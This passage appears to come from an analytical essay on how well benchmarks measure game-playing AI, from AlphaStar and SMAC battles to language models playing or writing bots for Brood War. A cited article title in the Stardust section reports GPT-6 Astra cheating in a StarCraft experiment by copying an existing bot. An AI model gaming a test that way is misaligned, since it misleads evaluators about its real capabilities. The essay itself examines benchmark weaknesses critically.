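averaged over a range of tasks. The top line is large when the test requires solutions that the system couldn't simply take over from training. Prior knowledge is whatever useful information about the task the system had at the start, and experience is the information it received while learning. Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of the shortest possible programs, which nobody can calculate in general. The formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests than as a way to give AlphaStar a number.

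Still, AlphaStar would fairly clearly score badly. Besides all the recordings and league play, it had some knowledge of the game that DeepMind built in, such as which parts of a human strategy to reward. The formula's numerator is modest, because AlphaStar's ladder opponents were new to it but the units and maps were familiar, and many of the opponents' strategies would have appeared in the recordings. The formula also averages over many tasks, and AlphaStar had only one. Its skill at StarCraft is real, but it is weak evidence of an ability to learn other things.

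### What people bring to their first game

AlphaStar had far more experience than a human professional, even if we count all of the person's waking life before StarCraft II as preparation for the game. Someone who takes up the game at 20 has been awake for about 13 years, and the 3.4 years of professional practice bring the total to about 17. AlphaStar's recordings and league play add up to about 1,120 years. That is about 65 times the human total, compared with about 300 times if we count only the professional practice.

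The reply works much better for SCC, which used 30 years of play and roughly two years of recordings, less than twice the human total. SCC learned a narrower version of the game and had an advantage in speed, so this doesn't show that it learned nearly as efficiently as a person. But the huge gap between AlphaStar and people comes partly from how DeepMind trained AlphaStar, so we shouldn't treat the gap as a fixed property of reinforcement learning.

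People also inherit a good deal from evolution, and nobody knows how to convert that into years of play. Hours are a crude measure, because a beginner who sees a tank already expects it to be slow and powerful, while an agent has to learn this from recordings or results. Chollet argues that the calculation should include prior knowledge for people as well as machines. He suggests tests that rely only on basic knowledge nearly everyone has, such as that objects continue to exist and that we can count them. StarCraft isn't such a test, so we can compare how much people and agents practice but can't fully compare what they knew beforehand.

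### What a trained agent can take with it

AlphaStar's trained networks could not play any other game without changes, because their inputs are lists of StarCraft units and their outputs are StarCraft orders. Even within StarCraft, DeepMind used a separate network for each race, and ratings from Mathieu and colleagues suggest why. Before any extra training, the imitation agents with separate networks rated 109 points higher than the one with a shared network. If learning one race helped with the others, it didn't help enough to outweigh the disadvantage of sharing a network.

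SCC provides better evidence that skill can carry over within the game. Its league had only Terran players on the map Triton, but Wang, Song and colleagues also tested it against the other races and on Catalyst, a map that appeared in neither the recordings nor the league. On Catalyst, the imitation agent won 8% of its games against the strongest cheating built-in Protoss opponent and 9% against the Zerg one. After league training, it won 100% and 96%.

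But SCC, which always played Terran, had trained on human games against Protoss and Zerg during imitation, so those races weren't entirely new to it. The built-in AI is also much weaker than a professional, so an agent could play considerably worse on an unfamiliar map and still beat it every time. A series against the same professionals on both maps would have been a better test.

### What other projects can take from the methods

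AlphaStar's methods seem more likely to carry over to other tasks than its trained networks. Vinyals and colleagues write that the network design suits any task whose inputs mix images, lists and sets, and that league training could work in any multiplayer setting. They also note that imitation needs many human demonstrations and that the summary of human strategies required knowledge of StarCraft. The need for demonstrations matters because AlphaStar's shortened training runs failed without human data.

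DeepMind wrote in October 2019 that it expected the methods to apply to "many other domains", but this was a prediction, not a report of actual use. SCC, ROA-Star and DI-star were all limited to StarCraft. One documented use elsewhere is *TLeague* (2020), in which Tencent researchers ran league-style training in the shooting game ViZDoom and in Pommerman, a game about placing bombs. Both are quite different from StarCraft, but they are still games with clear winners, and they are easy to practise in large amounts.

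Many of AlphaStar's parts had proved useful elsewhere before DeepMind combined them. The transformer came from language processing, and AlphaGo had used imitation followed by reinforcement learning. Developers of language models now commonly train on human examples, then use reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying too far from the earlier model, much as AlphaStar did. That approach has its own history, so its use is evidence that the combination is useful but doesn't show that it came from StarCraft.

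There is much less evidence that what AlphaStar added carries over to other tasks, especially the league with its exploiters. Many practical tasks, such as tidying a house, have no opponent to train against.

### Games that are new to the agent

Chollet's approach has since led to a test based on games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Its small games come without instructions, so an agent has to act to find out what the controls do and how to win. A high score requires solving the games about as efficiently as people do. People can solve all of them, but the best AI model at launch scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

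That changed in July, when the foundation measured 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In September it published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*: 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differed because each run used a different harness, the software that feeds a model observations and carries out its actions. The lower score used a standard harness, which the foundation treats as the fair comparison between models. The higher one used features OpenAI designed to manage the information a model keeps during a long session.

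Which score to use depends on what counts as the system. It seems reasonable to include software that helps a model remember what it has done in any long task, but if the software contained hints about these particular games, Chollet's formula would count them as prior knowledge. OpenAI's features sound more like general memory aids, but 62.7% is still the safer figure for comparing Astra with other models.

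The near-zero scores in March were good evidence for Chollet's view that a system can be very capable at familiar tasks and still learn unfamiliar ones poorly. His argument about AlphaStar also still holds, since nothing in these results suggests that an agent trained only on StarCraft could learn another game quickly. But Astra's scores are strong evidence against the further claim that trained systems in general need a lot of practice on each new game before they can handle it.

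The results also support the view that learning methods scale, but not because of AlphaStar's skill, since Astra is a general-purpose model with far broader training. Its developers knew the test's format for months and could have trained it on similar games, though the foundation doesn't publish the games it uses for these scores. The test counts the actions a model takes in each new game but not its earlier training, which Chollet's formula would include as far as it was relevant. Even a score of 99.9% therefore shows only that Astra learned these games quickly once it started playing them, and it may have needed far more preparation than a person to do so.

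## What win rates in small battles measure

Few research groups have access to anything like the 400,000 TPU-hours AlphaStar used. Many of those that work with StarCraft II instead study small battles without mining, building or scouting. The best-known collection of these battles is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues introduced in a 2019 paper of the same name.

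AlphaStar gave orders to a whole army, but in SMAC every unit is a separate agent with its own limited view, and the agents can't send each other messages. A group of robots with poor radio contact would face a similar problem.

### Three Stalkers against five Zealots

In one of SMAC's 14 scenarios, three Stalkers face five Zealots controlled by the game's built-in AI. Stalkers shoot from a distance and Zealots fight at close range, where they easily win. The Stalkers therefore have to "kite" the Zealots, which means running away, turning to shoot, and running again before the Zealots catch up. They have to keep this up for at least 100 time steps.

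Each agent observes only what is within nine units of distance. It receives the distance, relative position, health, shield and unit type of every ally and enemy in that circle. It cannot distinguish a teammate outside the circle from a dead one. At each step, a living Stalker can stop, move in one of four directions, or attack one of the enemies within six units of distance. It therefore has at most ten choices per step, compared with AlphaStar's 10^26.

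The agents share a reward for the damage they do, with a bonus of 10 points for each kill and 200 for winning the battle. SMAC then scales the total so that a perfect battle is worth about 20. A Zealot has 150 points of health and shield, so here the unscaled maximum is

5 × 150 + 5 × 10 + 200 = 1,000,

and the scaling divides by 50. A team that kills four Zealots and then loses still earns 4 × 160 / 50 = 12.8. This gives the agents useful feedback long before their first victory, but the published score counts only wins.

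The learning algorithm can use everything on the map during training, but in the test each agent has to act on its own observations. The strongest method in 2019, QMIX, trains each agent to estimate the future reward from each of its possible actions. A second network combines these into an estimate for the whole team, and its design ensures that the team's estimate never falls when one agent's estimate rises. So if every agent picks the action it rates highest, the team gets the combination with the highest joint estimate. Because of this constraint, QMIX can't properly represent cases where one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same moment.

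QMIX won 87% of battles in the Stalker scenario. Agents that learned independently, each treating its teammates as part of the surroundings, won 45%. A simple script that sends the whole team at the nearest enemy never won. Memory was also crucial, because agents without it did not learn to kite effectively. A high win rate therefore seemed to require quite sophisticated teamwork.

### Winning by the clock

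By 2022, algorithms won nearly every battle in most of the scenarios. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) asked how much the agents needed to observe to win this often. They trained agents that knew only which unit they were and how many time steps had passed, not the health or position of any unit. These agents could learn little more than a fixed schedule of actions, such as "move east for four steps, then attack enemy number two".

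The team used two learning methods, QMIX and MAPPO. MAPPO is an actor–critic method whose critic has access to the whole battlefield during training. The table compares their results with some of the win rates from 2019.

| Battle | Nearest-enemy script, 2019 | QMIX, 2019 | Agents with only the time step, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots against the same | 90% | 99% | As good as with full observations |
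| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against the same | 42% | 97% | As good as with full observations |
| 20 Zerglings and 4 Banelings against the same | 43% | 85% | As good as with full observations |
| 27 Marines against 30 | 0% | 49% | Much worse, but still a high win rate |
| 2 Colossi against 64 Zerglings | 0% | 58% | Good with QMIX, no learning with MAPPO |
| 5 Marines against 6 | 0% | 70% | Failed |
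| 6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings in a corridor | 0% | 1% | Failed |

The first row isn't very surprising, since a simple script wins 90% of those battles. The second row is more surprising because the script loses more often than it wins. Altogether, there were only four scenarios in which neither method could learn a good timetable.

A fixed schedule of actions can work because SMAC's battles barely vary. Both armies start with the same units in the same places every time, and the built-in AI follows the same rules, so the enemy mostly repeats its actions if the agents repeat theirs.

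The agents still had some information about their enemies. SMAC gives each agent a list of the actions it can currently take, and an enemy appears on the list only when it is close enough to attack. The agent can therefore tell which enemies are in range, which is useful in a fight. The experiment shows that agents can win some battles with very little information, but not that they can win with none.

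In a second experiment, Ellis and colleagues tried to predict the reward estimates of trained QMIX teams from the time step alone, with all observations hidden. The typical error was 5–10% of the average estimate for most of a battle. This is weaker evidence than the first experiment because a team that nearly always wins will collect its reward on a similar schedule each time. Its estimates would be easy to predict even if its agents were constantly reacting to the enemy.

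### Making the battles less predictable

SMACv2, Ellis and colleagues' replacement for SMAC, draws each team at random from three unit types. A team of five can have 21 compositions, and a team of twenty can have 231. Starting positions are also random. In some battles the two armies mirror each other across the map, and in others the enemy surrounds the agents from four directions. SMAC gave every unit the same sight and attack range. SMACv2 uses each unit type's real ranges from the game, but with a minimum attack range of two, because close combat was otherwise too difficult for agents.

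Agents given only the time step could not learn a good policy on any of the new maps. They presumably still had the list of available actions, so that list alone can't be enough to win. Ordinary agents won roughly half their battles when the armies were equal, but very few when 20 units faced 23. These results are hard to judge because some of the random battles may be impossible to win.

SMACv2 tests agents on battles they haven't fought before, drawn with the same probabilities as in training. An agent that does well can handle new mixtures of familiar units, but its score doesn't measure how it would cope with a new unit type or an enemy that fights differently.

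The team also made a harder version in which agents must rely on each other's information. Only the first agent to spot an enemy can observe it, even if others later come close. The agents no longer receive the list of available actions, because it revealed too much. Since they can't send messages, a teammate has to work out where the enemy is from what the first agent does. QMIX and MAPPO struggled to reach even modest win rates, although both came close to solving some of the same maps when every agent could observe nearby enemies.

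### Enemies that learn

Random starts don't stop agents from exploiting a predictable enemy. *StarCraft+* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets a second learning algorithm control the other army. Its system, SC2BA, trains both sides at once for 10 million steps. The team paired eight algorithms with each other and with copies of themselves in seven battles between equal armies.

Algorithms that win nearly 100% of battles against the built-in AI had much lower and less stable win rates against opponents that were also learning, because each side kept adapting to the other. An algorithm called DOP led in four of the seven scenarios for most of training, and QMIX led in two.

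A high win rate with the smaller army partly measures how badly the larger one fights. The built-in AI evidently made some of SMAC's battles easier than they looked. In 2019, QMIX's ten Marines beat the built-in AI's eleven in 97% of battles. Li and colleagues write that nine Marines can't beat ten, which is presumably true only when both sides fight equally well.

But a learning enemy makes the scores harder to interpret. If two algorithms play each other and there are no draws, their win rates add up to 100% however well they fight. A rise from 40% to 50% may mean that an algorithm improved or that its opponents got worse. Algorithms can also form a circle in which each beats the next, as in AlphaStar's league. Testing the trained teams against a fixed set of other opponents would help tell these possibilities apart.

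### Battles that need a plan

Other researchers thought SMAC focused too much on controlling units and too little on strategy. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the 12 scenarios of *HLSMAC* around the Thirty-Six Stratagems, a classical Chinese collection of military tricks. The maps are about 80 by 80, compared with 32 by 32 in SMAC, and units can use more of their special abilities.

One scenario comes from a war in 354 BC, when an army from Wei besieged the capital of Zhao. Zhao's allies attacked Wei's capital, so the besiegers had to hurry home and fell into an ambush. In the StarCraft version, eight Hellions (fast vehicles) and six Marines attack the agents' main building while the agents' seven Zealots are too far away to return in time. But if the Zealots approach the enemy's main building, all the attackers turn back to defend it. The Hellions arrive before the Marines, so the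 Zealots can fight the two groups separately.

Hong and colleagues trained 21 learning algorithms for 2 million steps each. Nearly 80% of the algorithm and scenario combinations had a win rate of zero. Language models won only 3 of 432 trials. The strongest algorithm, dTAPE, won 97% of battles in the siege scenario and did well in four others. In three scenarios, no algorithm won any battles.

Yet agents could win without the intended trick. In a scenario where 16 Zerglings face four Hellbats (armoured vehicles with flamethrowers), an algorithm called RIIT won 88% of battles on average over three training runs, but replays showed that it had not used the trick. The researchers therefore also took other measurements, such as how close units came to important targets and how often they used special abilities. In one scenario, a human expert used two special abilities per battle, while the learning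 algorithms used from zero to 600.

Even the intended solution may require less strategic thought than a person would put into it. In the siege scenario, a rule in the map sends the attackers home whenever the Zealots approach the attackers' base. An agent can discover by trial and error that walking there leads to more wins, without learning that the enemy values its base. It would be worth testing agents given only the time step here too, and moving the enemy base between battles to see whether the agents still go to it.

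Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate a simpler strategic choice in *Two-Bridge*. A cliff divides the map, and only two bridges cross it. The agents control five Marines and can win either by reaching a marked beacon or by killing every enemy, but reaching the beacon ends the battle, so they can't do both. There are three, five or eight enemies, and the agents may be closer to the beacon, closer to the enemies or equally far from both, which gives nine versions of the map. There is no fog of war, and the agents have five minutes.

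The experiments ran on one workstation with a single graphics card. Three algorithms trained for 10 million steps on each version, and the resulting agents ran out of time in most final tests. The agents reached the beacon more often when it was close, but they rarely killed all the enemies, even with five units against three.

Going to the beacon is usually a better plan than fighting, because nobody guards it and reaching it earns a final reward of 25, compared with 10 for killing the enemies. An agent that always heads for the beacon therefore hasn't necessarily weighed the alternatives. The timeouts seem to be real failures, because the penalty is 15 points for running out of time and only 10 for losing all the Marines. An agent that couldn't find a way to win would generally do better to attack and lose.

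### When a score is evidence of a skill

A high score is good evidence of a skill only if agents without that skill would score badly. Researchers can often check this by training such agents. The agents that received only the time step could not react to the enemy, yet they still scored well on many SMAC maps.

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to memory and teamwork in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*. They trained agents with and without memory in 37 scenarios from several popular benchmarks. Memory significantly improved results in only 16 of them (43%). An earlier paper, *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025), had raised similar doubts about some of the same benchmarks.

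Memory helped agents on all 12 maps of SMAX, a simplified re-creation of the StarCraft II battle benchmark SMAC that doesn't run the game itself. The agents may have used memory to keep track of hidden enemies, but they could also have used it to count time steps, which was nearly all an agent needed on some of the original SMAC maps.

Tessera and colleagues also measured whether one agent's information helps to predict another's actions. For agents A and B, they estimated

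I(what A has observed and done; B's next action | what B has observed and done),

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing tells us about another. The result is zero if A's experience adds nothing to a prediction based on B's own. They found a meaningful amount on six of nine maps modelled on SMAC and two of three modelled on SMACv2. The share is two-thirds in both cases, so the redesign may not have made teammates' information more important. Three maps are too few to be confident about that, though.

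This kind of check can also mislead if the agents are poor learners. Memory made no significant difference in Hanabi, a card game in which players must remember one another's hints. Tessera and colleagues think this is because their algorithms used memory poorly, not because the game doesn't require it.

Low scores need the same caution. The HLSMAC algorithms trained for 2 million steps, while each AlphaStar agent trained for about 190 billion. The steps aren't directly comparable, but an algorithm that wins no games after 2 million steps might still learn the stratagem with more training or better exploration.

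These scores are weak evidence of strength in the full game. Samvelyan and colleagues said they did not intend SMAC for training full-game agents, and its agents can't build even basic structures such as a Barracks. Good scores in the 2017 mini-games hadn't carried over to full games either. Researchers could test whether small battles are still a useful guide by training several learning methods on both the battles and the full game, then checking whether the methods that win more battles also win more full games.

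### Why researchers still use them

The best argument for small battles is that they take little enough computing to repeat. In 2019, a SMAC training run took 8 to 16 hours on one ordinary graphics card. Samvelyan and colleagues recommended five runs per scenario, so testing an algorithm on all 14 scenarios takes roughly 560 to 1,120 hours on such a card. Repeating AlphaStar's league five times would take about 2 million TPU-hours. Other teams can also keep SMAC's maps, enemy and rules, change one part of an algorithm, and check whether the difference in win rate is larger than the variation between runs.

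Win rates in small battles are most useful for the questions those battles were designed to answer, such as whether it helps to train a team with information its members won't have when they play. Comparing QMIX with independent learners gives useful evidence on that question, even if neither could play a full match of StarCraft. Ellis and colleagues recommend testing on several benchmarks, and the evidence is stronger if the result holds across them, because an algorithm may happen to suit the quirks of one.

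Flaws in a test are also easier to find when experiments need little computing. Ellis and colleagues' experiments on predicting reward estimates took about 1,500 hours on graphics cards, less than half a percent of the processor-hours in AlphaStar's final training run.

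## How language models do at StarCraft

Language models learn mostly from text, which includes strategy guides, match reports and the source code of many Brood War bots. A model can therefore explain how to stop a Zergling rush without having played a match.

Researchers have tested in two ways whether this knowledge helps a model win. In some tests, the model gives orders during the match. In others, it writes a bot in advance, and the bot plays without the model's help. Giving orders requires quick decisions, while writing a bot mostly requires good programming, so a model may do much better at one than the other. The older tests used StarCraft II, but the most informative tests of 2026 models used Brood War, and we can't tell from a model's result in one game how it would do in the other.

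### Giving orders in StarCraft II

TextStarCraft II, an interface from 2023, turns a match into text. The software regularly describes the player's resources, buildings and army, and any visible enemies. The model replies with orders such as "train Probe" (a Protoss worker) or "build Assimilator" (the Protoss gas building). Hand-written scripts then pick a worker, find a building site and control the army in a fight.

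This lets a slow model play a fast game, but it also leaves the model with fewer decisions to make. A list of unit counts omits an army's formation, the cliff behind it and the Stalker that is about to die. The model can order an attack but can't pull that Stalker back, so a win shows little about how well it controls individual units.

The interface's developers tested ten language models, and most of them beat level 5 of the built-in AI, two levels below Elite. Some models with extra training on the game did about as well as Gold-league players in real-time matches. These results are respectable for programs not designed to play StarCraft, but it is less clear how much the models contributed, because scripts handled so much of the play. One test is to have a program choose orders from the same list at random. When the TStarBots team did this with its own hand-written actions in 2018, random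 choices hardly ever won. That suggests scripts don't win by themselves, but the models' contribution would have to be measured separately for each interface.

Later interfaces gave the model more control. *LLM-PySC2*, by Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), connects language models to PySC2, the software library through which DeepMind's 2017 learning environment accepts orders. They describe it as the first environment to offer language models PySC2's complete set of actions, and it also lets several models work together. With the full set, a model can show more skill because it can decide where each group of units should stand. But it also has to give many more orders to achieve the same thing, so a slow model may play worse than it would with a simpler interface.

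Mistakes in the interface can also count against the model. In one hobbyist's log, the software rejected an order to build an Assimilator because the player had no Pylon. Most Protoss buildings need a Pylon nearby, but in StarCraft II an Assimilator doesn't. When a reader pointed out the error, the hobbyist agreed but expected it to have little effect on the results. That is probably right, since players usually build a Pylon early anyway. But the software would reject the order whether or not the model was applying the rules correctly, and nobody would notice the difference from the final score.

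A more common problem is that too few games are played. Suppose a new method wins 30 of 40 games (75%) against the built-in AI and an older one wins 24 of 40 (60%). If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large nearly one time in five. Researchers would need about 150 games with each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. They would also need to use the same language model for both, because a newer model may explain the whole improvement.

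TextStarCraft II's tests included GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The results are useful history, but they don't show how well a 2026 model would play StarCraft II.

### 171 games of Brood War

Ben Swerdlow, a software developer, built a version of Brood War that people could play only by giving instructions to AI agents. Friends who had played only a couple of StarCraft games did surprisingly well, and told him they had done little except ask their agent to attack. In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow then let the agents play each other without people.

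OpenAI's models used Codex as their harness and Anthropic's used Claude Code, both mainly programming tools. Several models played at different effort settings, which control how much reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The table lists the top ten of the leaderboard.

| Model and effort | Wins–losses | Actions per minute | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 18–0 | 12.6 | $10.54 |
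| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 16–2 | 17.2 | $15.11 |
| Claude Fable | 15–3 | 12.6 | $12.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 14–4 | 25.7 | $21.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 13–5 | 10.1 | $5.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 12–6 | 18.1 | $9.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12–6 | 10.5 | $20.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 11–7 | 8.0 | $3.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 9–9 | 23.8 | $0.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, extra high | 9–9 | 15.8 | $2.10 |

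There were 171 games in all, and each entrant in the table played 18, so presumably 19 entrants each played every other entrant once. If so, Astra's 18–0 record means it beat each of the others once, including its own medium and low settings. The 95% lower bound on its average win rate against this field is about 85%, so Astra was very likely the strongest model there.

The order of the other entrants is much less certain. One of the medium setting's two defeats must have come against the extra-high setting. Against the 17 opponents they shared, the extra-high setting scored 17–0 and the medium setting 16–1, a difference of one game.

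Astra was undefeated against other language models, but Swerdlow concluded that none of the models played Brood War beyond beginner level, and that a beginner using a photon rush (also called a cannon rush) would have won every game. His charts partly support this. Five minutes into a game, Astra had about 15 workers and eight army units, and Claude Fable had about 17 workers and eight army units. A Terran or Protoss player who trains workers continuously from only the starting building has more than 20 workers by then. But this is one observer's judgement from watching agents play each other. A few matches against real beginners or the game's built-in AI would be a better check.

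The agents had some good ideas. In Protoss games, Codex often sent a Probe across the map to attack the enemy's workers or buildings. A single Probe does very little damage, but the opposing agent often spent dozens of seconds working out how to respond and neglected everything else. Fable more often built up an economy and moved up the technology tree. In one game it won after reaching Mutalisks, the flying units Overmind used to win the 2010 tournament.

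The same agents were bad at keeping up production and collecting an army. Codex often divided the economy, army production and army control among subagents that exchanged little information. The subagent in charge of the army therefore sent each new soldier straight into the enemy base without waiting to gather a larger group. When Swerdlow helped direct Codex, it planned its attacks much better and its subagents worked together. Some of the failure therefore came from poor coordination rather than a lack of knowledge about the game. But Swerdlow's advice might also have supplied the strategic judgement the model lacked, so we can't tell from the improvement whether coordination or judgement was the larger problem.

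In another game, GPT-5.6 Terra lost its army and main base. It then flew its last Command Center towards the opposite corner of the map, where it survived another six minutes. DeepMind's 2017 agents had learned a similar trick from their rewards, whereas Terra may simply have drawn on existing information that Terran buildings can fly.

### The cost of thinking

A language model usually writes out its reasoning before it acts. A match of Brood War continues in the meantime, so the position has changed by the time the model's order arrives.

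A language model's reaction time is longer than the time it takes to produce orders. Suppose a model takes 20 seconds to read the state of the game, reason and send orders, then immediately starts again. An attack that begins at a random moment goes unnoticed for an average of ten seconds, until the next reading, and the orders in response arrive 20 seconds after that. The average reaction therefore takes 30 seconds, compared with about 0.3 seconds for AlphaStar. A small group of Zerglings can kill many workers in that time.

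The delay also slows the model's economy even when nobody is attacking. A Barracks takes about 15 seconds to train a Marine, so if the model orders one every 20 seconds, the Barracks is idle a quarter of the time. The model can queue up to five Marines at once, but it pays for all five immediately and can't spend those minerals on anything else, so experienced players queue very little. For a slow model, long queues are probably better than an idle Barracks.

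Actions per minute matter less than the delay before each action. In DeepMind's shortened tests, a StarCraft II agent limited to 26 actions a minute was still far stronger than the built-in Elite opponent. Astra's low setting acted at close to that rate in Brood War and played like a beginner. The comparison is rough because the games differ and the two tests may count actions differently. But AlphaStar's network chose each action in a fraction of a second, and it had learned which actions were worth taking from a huge number of games.

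More thinking should help when the benefit of better decisions outweighs the harm from the delay. Brood War Bench offers some evidence of when that happens. Astra won 14, 16 and 18 games at its low, medium and extra-high settings, while GPT-5.6 Sol won 12, 13 and 11. Swerdlow suggests that some lower settings did better because they spent less time thinking. Sol's results are too close together to support this, since a difference of two games out of 18 can easily be luck. Astra's steady rise is slightly better evidence that extra reasoning helped it, but even a four-game difference could be chance.

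Effort had a clearer effect on actions and costs. With more effort, both models took fewer actions per minute and, surprisingly, their games cost less. At its low setting, Astra took twice as many actions as at extra high and cost twice as much. This is probably because a model has to process a new description of the game each time it acts, so frequent short turns cost more than occasional long ones. Longer games at the low setting could also explain part of the difference.

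Slow reasoning doesn't explain every failure. In one 43-minute game, xAI's Grok 4.6 sent only six batches of commands and never trained a soldier. It wrote 11,138 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning. Even at 20 tokens a second, which is slow for a current model, that would take just over nine minutes, so the agent was apparently neither thinking nor acting for most of the game. Swerdlow thinks such failures came less from bad strategy than from not continuing to observe and act, and this estimate supports him.

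Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Scaling* that researchers often treat reasoning as a single attempt at a problem and overlook opponents, time limits and execution under pressure. Their benchmark therefore has language models play one-on-one, zero-sum games.

Results from turn-based games suggest that time pressure makes a large difference. The research group Epoch AI tested models on Slay the Spire, a card game with no time limit on decisions. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the best models could barely beat the game a few months earlier but now win over 90% of attempts at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Astra also scored well on ARC-AGI-3, whose games pause while a model reasons. But time pressure isn't the only difference between these games and Brood War, since they also have no bases to manage and no opponent who adapts.

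An easy way to test the effect of the clock directly would be to have the same models play Brood War twice, once in real time and once with the game paused whenever a model is reasoning. DeepMind's 2017 environment already waited for its agents this way. If Astra played like an experienced amateur with the clock stopped, its beginner-level results would mostly reflect slowness. If it still sent soldiers into the enemy base one at a time, it would need better judgement as well as more speed.

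### An hour to write a bot

A model that writes a bot can do all its reasoning before the match. The finished program reacts within a fraction of a second and needs almost no computing power. LLM Skirmish, a benchmark from early 2026, used this approach because its makers wanted to test coding, which they consider the greatest strength of current models. Its strategy game is related to Screeps, which people also play only by writing code.

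*A New Approach to Solving SMAC Task* (2024) describes a system in which a language model reads a description of a small StarCraft II battle from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) and writes a decision tree, a program made of nested if–then rules. Ordinary learning algorithms may need a million steps of practice for such a battle and produce a network that is hard to read, whereas a person can read the decision tree and see why a unit retreats. But SMAC's battles start the same way every time, and a fixed set of rules can win some of them without much tactical skill.

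The task in StarSkirmish is to produce a bot that can play full matches of Brood War. Its creator, Kai McPheeters, has published two versions. The setup below is from the later one, *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, released on 15 October (McPheeters, 2026).

Each language model gets one hour to write a Protoss bot in C++, which many bot authors use because it runs fast. The model starts with a skeleton bot that only mines, along with the source code of three simple demonstration bots and two standard libraries. One library, BWEM, analyses the map to find features such as narrow passages and places for new bases. The other, FAP, simulates a fight so the bot can estimate whether to attack, much as UAlbertaBot did in 2012.

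During the hour, the model can compile its code, play practice games, and read a summary of each game and its own bot's log. If it learns that its first soldiers arrived too late to stop a rush, for instance, it can change the build order before playing again. Whatever is in the folder when the hour ends is the final entry, and if that code doesn't compile, the model has no working bot.

All games are Protoss against Protoss on three two-player maps. Each model goes through the whole process five times, producing five bots. Each bot plays 18 games, six per map, against each of 13 fixed opponents, for a total of 234 games per bot and 1,170 per model. This is far more than in most tests of language models at StarCraft.

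The score is the percentage of those games that the model's bots win. Three of the 13 opponents are the demonstration bots whose code the model could read. A bot that always beat these three and lost every other game would score about 23%. A bot that always beat them and scored 38% would have won only about 19% of its games against the other ten opponents.

GPT-6 Astra came first, clearly ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 followed with scores between 37 and 39. McPheeters treats these three as tied, and the variation between runs supports him. Gemini's best and worst bots were 18 points apart, so its five-run average could easily be several points too high or too low. The gap between best and worst was nine points for Astra and eight for Opus 5.5. Sol cost just over a tenth as much per run as Astra, so someone could have Sol write about nine bots for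 the price of one from Astra and keep the best.

### Stardust and the other opponents

The strongest human-written bots were still far better than anything the language models wrote. Astra's bots won 7% of their games against Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, or about 19 of 270. That is a rating gap of roughly 450 points under the Elo formula used in chess.

Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen's Stardust is a Protoss bot written in C++. It uses BWEM and a modified version of FAP, the same two libraries that StarSkirmish provides. Its wins include the tournament at the 2020 Conference on Games and the 2020/21 Student StarCraft AI Tournament, according to Bauer's *GPT-6 Astra schummelt bei StarCraft-Experiment und kopiert einfach einen bestehenden Bot*. Nielsen's public code repository, *Stardust*, contains 2,123 commits. He says he has mostly optimised the bot for tournaments against other bots.

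The opponents also include Locutus, Nielsen's previous bot. In 2018, other people entered so many slightly altered copies of Locutus in tournaments that he added a condition to Stardust's licence. Anyone may use the code, but they need his written consent to enter a modified version in a StarCraft AI competition.

The 7% result compares an hour of a model's work with years of human work. It is good evidence that a language model can't replace a leading bot author in an hour, but it doesn't show whether the models are better or worse programmers than people, because nobody gave a human programmer the same skeleton and the same hour. A good programmer who knew Brood War might also win very few games against Stardust after an hour's work. StarSkirmish's results would be much easier to interpret if they included a few such programmers.

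The conditions favour the language models in one respect, because they practise against the same opponents, on the same three maps, that decide their scores. A model could discover that a certain bot never defends against an early attack and write a rule to exploit that, without making its own bot any better in general. The final games use new random seeds, so the bot can't just replay a fixed game, but the opponents' habits stay the same. People who write bots usually have to prepare for more variety. Brood War bot tournaments may use ten maps, some of which the organisers choose from a long list, and entrants meet new or updated bots. McPheeters acknowledges that real tournament conditions are significantly harder.

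AlphaStar's developers kept some test opponents out of its league to check for this kind of problem. StarSkirmish could do the same by letting models practise against eight of the ten human-written bots and testing them against all ten. If the models won much less often against the two unfamiliar bots than against equally strong familiar ones, they would mostly have learned how to beat particular programs.

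Some of Astra's success may also come from its training data. Since 2011, the AIIDE tournament has required entrants to publish their code, and much of it is online. A language model may have learned from this code how a Brood War bot normally assigns workers or decides when to retreat. Using such knowledge is legitimate, and human bot writers use it too. But it makes StarSkirmish a weaker test of whether a model can work out a new strategy. A bot-writing test for a newly released game would be harder.

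A bot's results against other bots don't show how well it would play against people. In 2017, Song Byung-gu beat four leading bots without much trouble. Stardust came later and is probably much better than those four, but its results in bot tournaments don't show how it would do against a professional.

### What changed between the versions

In the earlier version of *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026), published on 26 September, Astra and Opus 5.5 were practically tied for first place. Less than three weeks later, Astra was clearly ahead and Opus 5.5 was level with two other models. Several parts of the test had changed at once, so the results don't show that Astra had improved or that Opus had got worse.

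| | Version 0.1 | Version 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 10 | 9, only some of them the same |
| Harness | One neutral harness for all | Each company's own coding tool |
| Reasoning effort | High | Maximum (high for Gemini 4 Argon) |
| Opponents | 12 reference bots and the other models' bots | 13 reference bots |
| Games per pair of bots | 6 | 18 |
| Score | Scaled from Elo ratings | Percentage of games won |

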